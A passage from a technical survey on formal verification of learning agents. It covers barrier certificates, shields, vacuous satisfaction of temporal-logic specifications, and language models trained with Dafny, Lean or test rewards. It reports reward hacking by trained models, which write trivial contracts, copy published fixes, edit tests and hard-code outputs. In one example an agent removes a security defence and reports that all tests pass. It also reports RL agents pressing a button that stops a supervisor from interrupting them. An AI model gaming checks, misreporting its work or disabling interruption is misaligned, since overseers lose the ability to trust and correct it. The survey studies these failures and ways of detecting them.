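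The second part of this argument is an example of a barrier certificate, which describes a set of states that contains all initial states but no unsafe ones, and that no step can leave. It proves a rule such as G ¬decoration for runs of any length, which repeatedly computing reachable sets usually cannot do.

For a neural policy, a second neural network often learns the certificate from data. The learned certificate can be wrong, so a verifier still has to check the condition in every relevant state, considering the policy, the certificate and the dynamics together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates change where the difficulty of verification lies but do not remove it. A verifier that divides each state variable into ten intervals has to check 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six.

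The guarantee also requires knowing the environment's dynamics, or at least bounds on what can happen next. In the example, a gust that pushes the robot 0.3 metres breaks the guarantee, because a robot 1 metre away could then end up at 1.1 metres.

### Checking a learned model

When the dynamics are unknown, an algorithm can learn a small model from the agent's experience and run a model checker on it. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) train an encoder that maps each continuous state to one of finitely many latent states, and they learn transition probabilities and rewards for those latent states. They also train a simpler policy that imitates the original but chooses its actions from the latent state alone. The guarantee applies to this simpler policy, so the designer has to deploy it in place of the original.

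Two measurements show how good the model is. L_R is the average difference between real and predicted rewards. L_P is the average distance between the real distribution of the next latent state and the predicted one. Both are averages over the states that the policy visits. The average difference in behaviour between a real state and its latent counterpart is then at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

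For a rule that concerns only labels, the bound has no reward term. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the bound is 0.099. If the model checker finds a discounted probability of 0.95 for reaching the goal safely, the real value is within about 0.1 of this, on average over the states the policy visits. With L_P = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which is almost the full range of a probability.

The bound is much weaker for rarely visited states, where accidents often happen. For two particular states with the same latent state, the bound is multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the proportion of time the policy spends in s. If the policy spends 1% of its time in each, the factor is 200 and the bound rises from 0.099 to about 20.

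Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the encoder preserves the labels, so it must never put a decorated cell and an empty one into the same latent state. The environment has to be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every part of it. Tasks that restart after each episode can meet this condition.

L_R and L_P are estimated from samples. *Deep SPI* (2025) derives how many samples are enough for a related bound to hold with probability 1 − δ. The number grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error ε takes four times as many samples. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a rarely used shortcut, and the learned model predicts that the shortcut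 is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there.

### Proofs inside the training loop

A policy that passes a check after training may have caused damage during training. Verifying the network after every update would prevent this but is usually too slow. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best verifiers of the time could not verify a single network from its experiments within half an hour. The paper's method, REVEL, avoids this by proving only a simpler policy safe.

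The agent has a neural policy f, a shield g and a set of states φ. The shield is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. The set φ contains the initial states and no unsafe states, and an agent that follows g can never leave it. In each state s, the agent computes every state that the action f(s) could lead to in the worst case. If all of them are in φ, it takes that action. Otherwise it follows g.

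Suppose a robot moves along a corridor and must stay in the set φ, the positions between x = 0 and x = 10. Each movement can be off by up to 0.5. At x = 7, the network proposes to move by 2. The robot will end up between 8.5 and 9.5, so it follows the network. At x = 8, the same movement could take it to 10.5, so it uses the shield, which moves it halfway towards the middle of the corridor. From any point in φ, the shield leads to a position between 2 and 8. The robot therefore stays in φ whatever the network proposes.

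Training repeats three steps:

1. Lift: a neural network learns to imitate the current shield, which gives a combined policy (g, φ, f).
2. Update: ordinary reinforcement learning changes f. The proof involves only g and φ, so it remains valid.
3. Project: the algorithm searches for a new piecewise linear shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and that it can prove safe, together with a new φ.

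The third step distinguishes REVEL from methods with a fixed shield. As the shield improves, it blocks fewer useful actions. This also helps learning, because the network learns nothing useful from steps on which the shield acts in its place. Accordingly, the bound that Anderson and colleagues prove on REVEL's loss of performance gets worse as the shield intervenes more often.

They tested REVEL on ten control tasks and compared it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose reward included a penalty for violations, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. Each of these two methods broke the safety rule during training in eight of the ten tasks. Average violations per training run varied widely:

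| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Road | 0 | 0 |

REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks. It beat a version with a fixed shield in four, two of them by a large margin. But in eight of the ten tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87% of the training time. In the slowest, it took about 7.7 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for the network.

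The proofs rely on a worst-case model that the researchers built by hand for each task, replacing curves such as sines with straight upper and lower bounds. If the real system can behave outside these bounds, the guarantee no longer holds. A person also has to supply the first safe shield. Later methods train certificates or probabilistic shields along with the policy, but Delgrange writes that they either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large environments.

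### What test runs can show

Testing needs no model and works for a policy of any size. As with checking labels, a designer who sees no violation in 3,000 independent runs can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. One violation in 3,000 runs raises this limit to about 0.16%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, the designer needs about three million runs without a violation.

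The 0.1% limit on the violation rate applies only to the distribution of situations in the tests. Suppose 30 of the test runs, or 1%, took place at night. Those runs alone show only that the violation rate at night is below about 9.5%, so the 0.1% limit no longer applies if the robot then works mostly at night.

The designer must also choose the policy before the test. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. If a designer tests 20 such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The same problem arises when a team repeatedly fixes its agent and tests it on the same situations.

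Falsification, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, searches for a run that breaks the specification. It usually finds faults faster than random testing, but a search that finds none does not bound the violation rate, because the runs are not a random sample.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it examines | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop search | the reward machine | a coarse model that includes every possible loop at its shortest length | avoiding the task never pays better than completing it |
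| Conditions on reward values | individual rewards | correct ranges for all signals | every reward in the model meets the condition |
| Probabilistic model checking | the policy in a finite model | correct transition probabilities and labels | the probability that a run satisfies the formula |
| Neural network verification | single decisions of the policy | a region that contains the relevant inputs | no input in the region leads to a forbidden action |
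| Certificate | the policy and the dynamics | correct bounds on every possible next state | every run stays in the safe set or reaches the target |
| Latent-model checking | a simpler policy in a learned model | enough samples, an ergodic environment, preserved labels | results in the model are close to the real ones on average |
| REVEL | the symbolic shield | a correct worst-case model and a safe first shield | the agent breaks no safety rule during training |
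| Random testing | the complete agent | independent runs in the same situations as in use | an upper limit on the violation rate at a chosen confidence |

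## Specifications that are satisfied without having any effect

A policy can satisfy a formula in every run even though one of the clauses never comes into play. Take the clause

G(act → F reset),

which requires that whenever act is true, reset is true then or later. A policy that never triggers act satisfies this clause without ever resetting anything. Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction. A proof that the policy satisfies the clause is correct, but it gives no information about what the agent would do after act. If a person or a fault triggers act after deployment, the agent may never have learned to reset.

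The problem is well known from hardware verification. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is vacuously true of any system where no request occurs. They cite IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem.

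Whether vacuous satisfaction is a problem for an agent depends on the clause. An office robot that never spills coffee vacuously satisfies "if you spill coffee, wipe it up", which is what its owners want. But a robot can also vacuously satisfy "if someone calls you, come to them" by staying out of earshot, which defeats the purpose of the clause. Both clauses have the form G(a → F b), so a person has to judge which vacuities matter. A learning agent also often controls whether the trigger a occurs. Since a only creates an obligation, a reward for satisfying the formula gives the agent no reason to make a true.

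### Making the reset impossible

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, tests for vacuity in trained policies. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. This version also has an act square and a reset square, and the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through act and then reset, while the other avoids act. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same return.

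Replacing reset with "false" in the formula makes reset impossible and distinguishes the two routes. The last clause becomes G ¬act, because the agent can no longer meet the obligation that act creates. The route that avoids act still satisfies this stronger formula, so reset made no difference to it. The other route violates the stronger formula, so it satisfied the original only because it included the reset.

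The conditional vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its successful runs in which the clause was unnecessary:

V(π) = P(the run satisfies the stronger formula | it satisfies the original one).

If a policy satisfies the original formula in 90% of its runs and the stronger one in 60%, its score is 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the original formula.

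The test works well for conditional clauses but not for simple prohibitions. To make G ¬hole harder to satisfy, one has to replace "hole" with "true", and no run can satisfy the resulting formula, so every policy scores 0, even on a map without holes. Formulas that repeat a proposition are also difficult, because researchers disagree about what vacuity should mean for them. Gurfinkel and Chechik compare three definitions.

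### The 2026 audit

Bacchiani trained agents in nine small environments, in most cases 50 times with each of three rewards:

- The task-only reward is the environment's own and ignores the formula.
- The sparse reward pays the agent once, at the end of the run, if the run satisfies the formula.
- The shaped reward adds potential-based shaping to the sparse one, which leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

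The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, and its state included the part of the formula it still had to satisfy. Each environment was small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Training stopped when the learned values matched those of the optimal policy or the largest episode budget ran out.

The environment may cause a high vacuity score, so the audit compares a policy's score with two baselines. The first is the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could have. The second is the average score of the other trained policies that have a similar task return and whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of the policy's own. The policy's excess vacuity is its score minus this average.

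The audit sorts the results into six regimes:

| Regime | Meaning | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | equally good policies differ in vacuity, depending on the reward used in training | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | the clause plays the same role whatever the reward | taxi, office with avoidable decorations, water tank |
| Attenuation | vacuity varies between policies, but the reward does not explain it | office with coffee and mail in either order |
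| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | the task's own reward and the formula favour different policies | interruption button, water tank |
| Learnability or stability split | a satisfying policy exists, but some rewards do not reliably lead to it | two grids with coloured zones, two safety tests |
| Ablation hazard | weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | published specifications |

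FrozenLake is the only case of matched excess:

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% confidence interval | Policies that avoid act (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is a reconstruction. FrozenLake is deterministic here, so a policy that does not randomise scores either 0 or 1. The counts in the column reproduce all three published averages. (One task-only policy never satisfied the formula and has no score.) Even with shaping, then, about half of the policies never had to reset anything. The sparse and shaped rewards have the same best policies, so the difference in their results comes from which of these policies Q-learning happens to find.

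In the taxi environment, one clause requires the taxi to return to a certain place if it receives a maintenance warning. Every trained policy avoided the warning, so the clause was vacuous under all three rewards. In the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, by contrast, the valve has to keep switching, so the clauses about switching always applied under the sparse and shaped rewards. In the office, the formula allowed the robot to fetch coffee and mail in either order, and each order went unused in roughly half of the policies. This is harmless because the formula lets the robot choose.

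The formula for the interruption task requires the agent to reach a goal without pressing a button that prevents a supervisor from stopping it. With the task-only reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button. No agent pressed it with either the sparse or the shaped reward, and these agents satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible in this environment.

In other environments, some rewards never produced a satisfying policy. On a 9 × 9 grid from the 2017 shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent has to visit coloured zones in order, avoid walls, and not stay on a bomb for too long. Shaping produced a satisfying policy in all 28 runs. The task-only and sparse rewards never did, even in checks with up to a million episodes for the task-only reward and two million for the sparse one. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, shaping succeeded in all 11 runs and the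 other two rewards in none. The sparse reward has the right optimum on these grids, but the agent almost never finds it. By contrast, in a task where drinking whisky makes the agent's later actions unreliable, only 27 of 50 task-only runs gave a fully safe policy at first, but longer training fixed this.

These results all come from environments that a computer can solve exactly, and the only evidence that the choice of reward changes vacuity among equally good policies comes from one map. Bacchiani repeated that experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning settings, and with SARSA, a related algorithm. These checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of the settings, but they provide little evidence about neural policies. For a large network, one could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs, but the lowest possible score and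 the comparison with equally good policies would be much harder to approximate.

### Why weakening a clause and retraining may show nothing

Bacchiani proves that it can be meaningless to test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, training again and comparing the policies. In the FrozenLake formula, such a test could replace "reset" with "true", so that the last clause is always satisfied and only F goal ∧ G ¬hole remains.

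With the sparse reward, maximising the return means maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, so if a policy satisfies the original with probability 1, it does the same for the weakened formula and is optimal for both. This also holds for the shaped reward, which has the same optimal policies as the sparse one.

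Both eight-move routes are optimal with and without the reset clause. If the first agent avoids act and the retrained agent passes through act and reset, the difference may be due to chance. If both take the same route, the clause may still have had an influence. A retrained agent that triggers act and never resets would be more informative, because that behaviour is optimal only for the weakened formula. The theorem does not apply when no policy can satisfy the original formula with certainty.

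Many weakened formulas fail before this point. In the reset clause, replacing "act" with "false" has the same effect as replacing "reset" with "true", so retraining cannot show which of the two mattered. Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for such faults: 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a system that trains agents on many LTL tasks, and 24 reward-machine tasks. Of the 4,526 occurrences of clauses or parts of clauses in these specifications, only 631 (14%) passed the syntactic screen. A designer therefore cannot weaken an arbitrary clause and expect a valid experiment. The screen involved no training, so the count does not show that agents trained on the specifications ignore their clauses.

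A control experiment on FrozenLake used two incompatible objectives, one that required visiting the square labelled act and one that forbade it. No policy can satisfy both, so the theorem does not apply. All 50 runs with each objective converged to the right behaviour. The two groups' patterns of visited states differed by 0.618, on a measure where chance differences stay below 0.026. The method can therefore detect an influence of training, although rewarding one group for entering a square and the other for staying out is about as strong an influence as possible. The method has not been tested on the subtler effect of a reset clause.

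### Automated refinement

Some of the failures in the audit call for a change to the specification. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes AutoSpec, which makes such changes automatically when an agent fails to learn. AutoSpec works on specifications made up of steps such as "reach this region while staying inside that one". These steps form a graph in which each node is a region and each edge is a task with its own policy.

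If an edge's policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sampled runs and tries four procedures in turn. The first adjusts the target region and the region to avoid, which the table lists separately.

| Change | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target to the part that runs have reached | part of the goal region is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid the area where runs have failed | the shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
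| Add a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| Shrink the starting region | the goal is unreachable from some starting points | 40% | 80% |
| Add a route through another region | the direct route is blocked | 0% | not stated |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. For example, a run that reaches a smaller target inside the original one has also reached the original, and a run that passes through an extra waypoint still completes the original step. AutoSpec is not guaranteed to find a refinement whenever one exists.

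In a test with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the probability of completing the whole task from near 0 to about 60% with one learning algorithm. Another algorithm spread its exploration over all edges, leaving some with no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not compute a refinement. When the researchers randomised the walls and regions, success rose from about 20% to between 50% and 60%, while computation time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

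Part of the improvement on that edge may come from an easier test, because shrinking the starting region removes the hardest starting points. It also means the previous step has to reach a smaller area. The published algorithm accepts a refinement only if success exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to 99%. The refinements in the table reached at most 90%, so the experiments seem to have used a looser rule.

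AutoSpec addresses learnability, not vacuity, and the same kind of refinement can make vacuity worse. Suppose FrozenLake agents often fail after entering act. Forbidding act gives

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act,

which implies the original formula and is therefore a valid refinement. It is also the formula from the vacuity test, so no run that satisfies it ever needs the reset.

In synthesis, a program constructs a system directly from its specification. According to *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019), a system satisfies a specification non-vacuously if it does not also satisfy a stronger version, and a good synthesis procedure would construct a system that uses every part of the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) takes a simpler approach with language models that write specifications, giving no reward for conditions that are trivially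 true.

For a trained agent, Bacchiani recommends choosing the less vacuous of two equally good policies, or retraining towards it. The designer could do this by adding F act to the formula, which forces the agent to trigger act and then reset. But for the clause about spilled coffee, this would produce a robot that spills coffee to wipe it up. Bacchiani also recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger. The designer can start some episodes with coffee already on the floor and check whether the robot wipes it up, without giving it a reason to spill more.

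## Language models rewarded by proof checkers and tests

A symbolic checker can also supply the reward when a language model learns to write programs, specifications or proofs. The checker needs no human ratings and may be Lean, a test suite, or the verifier for Dafny, a programming language whose programs can carry formal contracts. But a checker can be correct every time and still reward the wrong behaviour, because it checks the model's output only against the specification it has.

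### From verdict to reward

In a Dafny contract, preconditions ("requires") restrict the inputs, and postconditions ("ensures") state what the program guarantees about its output. The verifier translates the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. The verifier fails to prove some correct programs, but any program that passes meets its contract.

The three Dafny studies below all train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each task, the model writes a group of K answers, and the checker gives each one a reward rᵢ. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

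Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If all K answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. When the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 8, this is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01. Designers therefore often give partial credit, such as for programs that compile but fail verification, although this also gives the model an easier way to earn reward.

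### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and the contract requires only that the result be in ascending order. This program earns the full reward:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Further clauses in the specification close this loophole step by step. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct result is [1, 3, 3].

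| The contract requires | A wrong result that it permits |
|---|---|
| ascending order | [] |
| ascending order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| ascending order, the same length and the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| ascending order and the same multiset of values | none |

A multiset records how often each value occurs, so the last contract permits exactly one output for each input, and no program can pass with a wrong output. The contract does not limit running time, though, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would also pass.

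In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan observed exploits of this kind during training. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems with Dafny contracts. The model earned 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for anything else, including answers that changed the contract or switched off verification. Its average reward on 265 other problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at that peak.

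Some of these programs met their contract without the model working out a solution. In a task called "Cowbell Packing", the contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the contract contained a helper function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called it. The second program is correct, but a model that copies the answer from the contract does not learn to derive it. Tan found these cases by inspecting the five problems that the software logged at each checkpoint, so they do not show how common such exploits were.

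Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on their difficulty, how faithfully each contract captured its task, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Filtering left 1,149 tasks. On held-out tasks from this set, a model's reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the lower reward does not measure how much of the earlier success came from exploits.

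A larger model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages between attempts. By the end, its programs passed verification on 31.1% of the held-out tasks. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successful runs passed on the first attempt, so the model rarely repaired a program using the error messages.

### When the model writes the specification

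*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task by giving models a finished program and having them write its contract. A reward for passing the verifier is easy to exploit for this task, because every program satisfies the contract "ensures true". With this reward, the share of contracts that verified went up while their quality kept falling. The models wrote trivial clauses in place of ones that were hard to prove.

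The researchers therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. If the reference has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model writes P′ and Q′, Dafny has to prove

P ⇒ P′ and P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q).

The first condition means the new contract covers every input the reference covers. This excludes "requires false", a precondition that lets any program verify because no input meets it. The second means the new contract guarantees at least as much about the output as the reference does, which excludes "ensures true" unless the reference also guarantees nothing.

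The contracts then became better, though a slightly smaller share of them verified. On programs assembled from several coding problems, the largest model (14 billion parameters) wrote a verified contract 14.0% of the time, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The share at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

This reward depends on the quality of the references, which Claude wrote, and it stops increasing once a contract matches its reference. *SpecRL* gives the example of a program that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference requires only that the item be in the list if the program returns "true", so it permits "false" in every case. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added that the result must be "true" if the first item matches. The contract earned full credit, although it still permitted "false" when the match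 came later in the list.

*SpecRL* replaces the reference with tests of completeness. Its developers run the program on many inputs, record the outputs and have a language model change them into plausible wrong ones, which a good contract rejects. One example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The table shows three increasingly complete contracts for its result m.

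| Input | Wrong output | For non-empty lists, m is at least every element | The same, and m is in the list | The same, and m is −1 for an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | permits | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | permits | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [] | 99 | permits | permits | rejects |
| **Reward** | | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |

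The model earns 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 according to the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. Under these rules alone, the vacuous contract "ensures true" would earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would earn 0.2. Vacuous contracts therefore earn 0, as do answers that alter the program or add unproved assumptions.

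With eight attempts per program, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced a verified contract for 16.8% of programs, up from 11.2% before. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. In a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the rejection rate further, from 22.2% to 29.4% on single attempts, but fewer contracts passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The tests are only useful together with the verifier, because a contract such as "ensures false" rejects every output, right or wrong.

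Even a perfect score shows only that the contract describes the program accurately. If the program for finding the largest number has a bug that makes it ignore the last element, it returns 4 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. A contract that requires the true maximum then fails to verify, but one that describes the buggy behavior can earn the full reward.

### Tests as rewards

Most existing software has tests but no formal contracts, so developers of coding agents often use tests as the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, describes turning bug fixes from GitHub into training tasks. Each task's tests must fail on the original code and pass after the known fix is applied.

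Tests check only the final program, so an agent that finds the published fix and copies it earns the full reward. Agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of the team's training runs, and 72% of the runs where they did so passed, compared with 60% overall. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the training environments and disabled internet access for tasks that did not need it.

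They then added a monitor that checks each run's commands, network access and edits for suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, another agent looked for new tricks to add to the list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
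|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes the tests, suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor is better if judged only by the tests. The improvement in the first row is less certain than it looks, because the same monitor penalised suspicious behaviour during training and counted it afterwards. A trick the monitor does not detect would count as an honest success.

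### Tasks whose tests contradict the description

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, alters the tests for its tasks so that they contradict the task description. An agent that follows the description fails these tests, so a pass indicates cheating. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that agents commonly edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs instead of pointing out the contradiction. It gives an 81% cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench but does not explain how this was measured.

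Cheating can also do damage. In one of their examples, an agent was instructed to preserve a defence against session hijacking, but an altered test contradicted this instruction. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before the agent starts, whereas run-time rules intercept its actions later. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for each input.
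2. A separate agent, using the same model, translates the tests' requirements into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which passes the input of each test to the Lean function and compares the output with what the test requires. If the function cannot represent a test, the connector marks the test as unsupported.
4. Lean evaluates the comparisons. If every test is supported and at least one fails, the result is a certificate of conflict.

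For example, one task requires four-digit years, so the year 1 should appear as "0001", but the altered test checks for "001". The Lean function adds zeros until the year has four digits, and Lean confirms that the function's output differs from what the test requires.

The certificate is a proof of

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)),

which means that no program f satisfies both the formalised description and the formalised tests. Although this covers all possible programs, the proof is a short calculation. The Lean function gives exactly one output for each input, so any program that agrees with it returns "0001" and fails the test.

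Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, and measured false alarms on the same tasks with the original tests. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly and took the majority of five votes.

| Method | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
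| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected no more conflicts than the judge, but it missed far fewer because it returned "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks, while the judge always gave a definite answer. An operator who holds back the inconclusive tasks as well as those flagged as conflicts catches about 92% of conflicts, but also holds back about 24% of the sound tasks.

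False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. If 5% of tasks contain a conflict, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol correctly flags 2.9% of all tasks and wrongly flags 5.7%, so only a third of its alarms are genuine, compared with 58% of the judge's. But a person can inspect a certificate to see exactly which requirement is supposed to conflict with which test.

The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard identified nine of them, eight with a certificate. It was inconclusive on twelve and wrongly cleared one.

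### What the certificate leaves unproved

The task description is in English, so Lean cannot check whether the function from the first step matches it. One could translate the description a second time and prove the two translations equivalent, but both might contain the same misunderstanding. A certificate therefore proves a conflict in the original task only if the description and tests were translated faithfully and the connector links the translations correctly.

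A single annotator manually audited 60 certificates, all for genuine conflicts, and classed 52 as faithful, two as weak and six as spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. Four of the spurious ones came from Kimi K3 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the audit included only correct verdicts, it does not measure how often a certificate is wrong about the task.

One certificate concerned an altered test that expected an error message where the description called for none. The Lean function could not represent an error, so the connector reported a failed test without checking what the test required. The theorem would have held for any test. As when a policy satisfies a clause vacuously, the verdict was correct, but the proof did not show that the test conflicted with the description.

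Among another 99 cases in which SpecGuard gave a wrong verdict, the connector was at fault in 69%, the formalised description in 20% and the translation of the tests in 8%. None of the errors came from Lean's proof checking.

SpecGuard can also wrongly certify a conflict when a description leaves something open. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description did not specify, so "inconclusive" was the appropriate answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 32% of its runs on these tasks, and these certificates made up about 9% of all those it issued. The model must have inferred the intended behaviour from the existing code or guessed it. If a description allows a list in any order, a Lean function still has to return it in one particular order, and a legitimate test that requires a different order will appear to contradict the description.

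SpecGuard also does not detect specifications that are merely too weak. "The result is at least 0" does not contradict the intended solution to the cowbell problem, because a correct program satisfies it. The same is true of a sorting contract that requires only ascending order. Wrong outputs like those in *SpecRL* could expose such contracts, but only if someone derives those outputs from the intended behaviour. For example, if the right answer is 5 and the contract also permits 7, the contract is too weak.

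### Whether a better checker can close the gap

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single checker can make a reward fully match what people intend. People cannot fully state what they want, and often notice an omission only when they see a program that exploits it. Every checker therefore measures a proxy, and training pushes the model towards outputs that satisfy the proxy but not the intention.

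The paper adds that a good reward has to be practical to run in large-scale training, reflect what the user wants, and withstand a model optimising against it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they check little of what the user wants. Language model judges check more of it but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and expensive. The paper concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the checker along with the model.

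The Dafny studies fit this account. Rewarding verification led to trivial contracts. Comparing with references stopped helping once the model matched them, and tests based on the program's outputs cannot reveal that the program is wrong. The Qwen team found the same pattern in web design. When a judge scored source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code. This did not happen when the judge operated the finished page in a browser.

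But the conclusion is too strong for tasks that people can specify completely, where a fixed specification may be enough. For example, the sorting contract with multisets will not become easier to exploit as models improve, at least through the output. Biyani and Dvijotham had a model write its own specifications for 187 small programming tasks that had human-written ones, and Lean proved 180 of the model's specifications equivalent to the human ones.

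Some of the supporting arguments also prove less than the paper suggests. The paper calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising an imperfect objective and cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem does not show that training will find a policy that exploits such an objective. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A proof checker does not have to decide this, because it can reject any program that comes without a valid proof.

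The monitoring experiment compares a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all. Without a fixed monitor for comparison, it does not directly test the claim about fixed rewards either. The case for continual updating is strongest for work such as repairing a large program or designing a web page, where nobody has a complete specification and a more capable agent has more ways to pass the checks without doing what the user wanted.

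## Why unexpected behaviour can escape a proof

A designer who has verified a reward constraint usually wants to conclude that the agent will behave as intended. This conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The formula expresses what the designer means.
2. The labels are true.
3. The reward is faithful to the formula.
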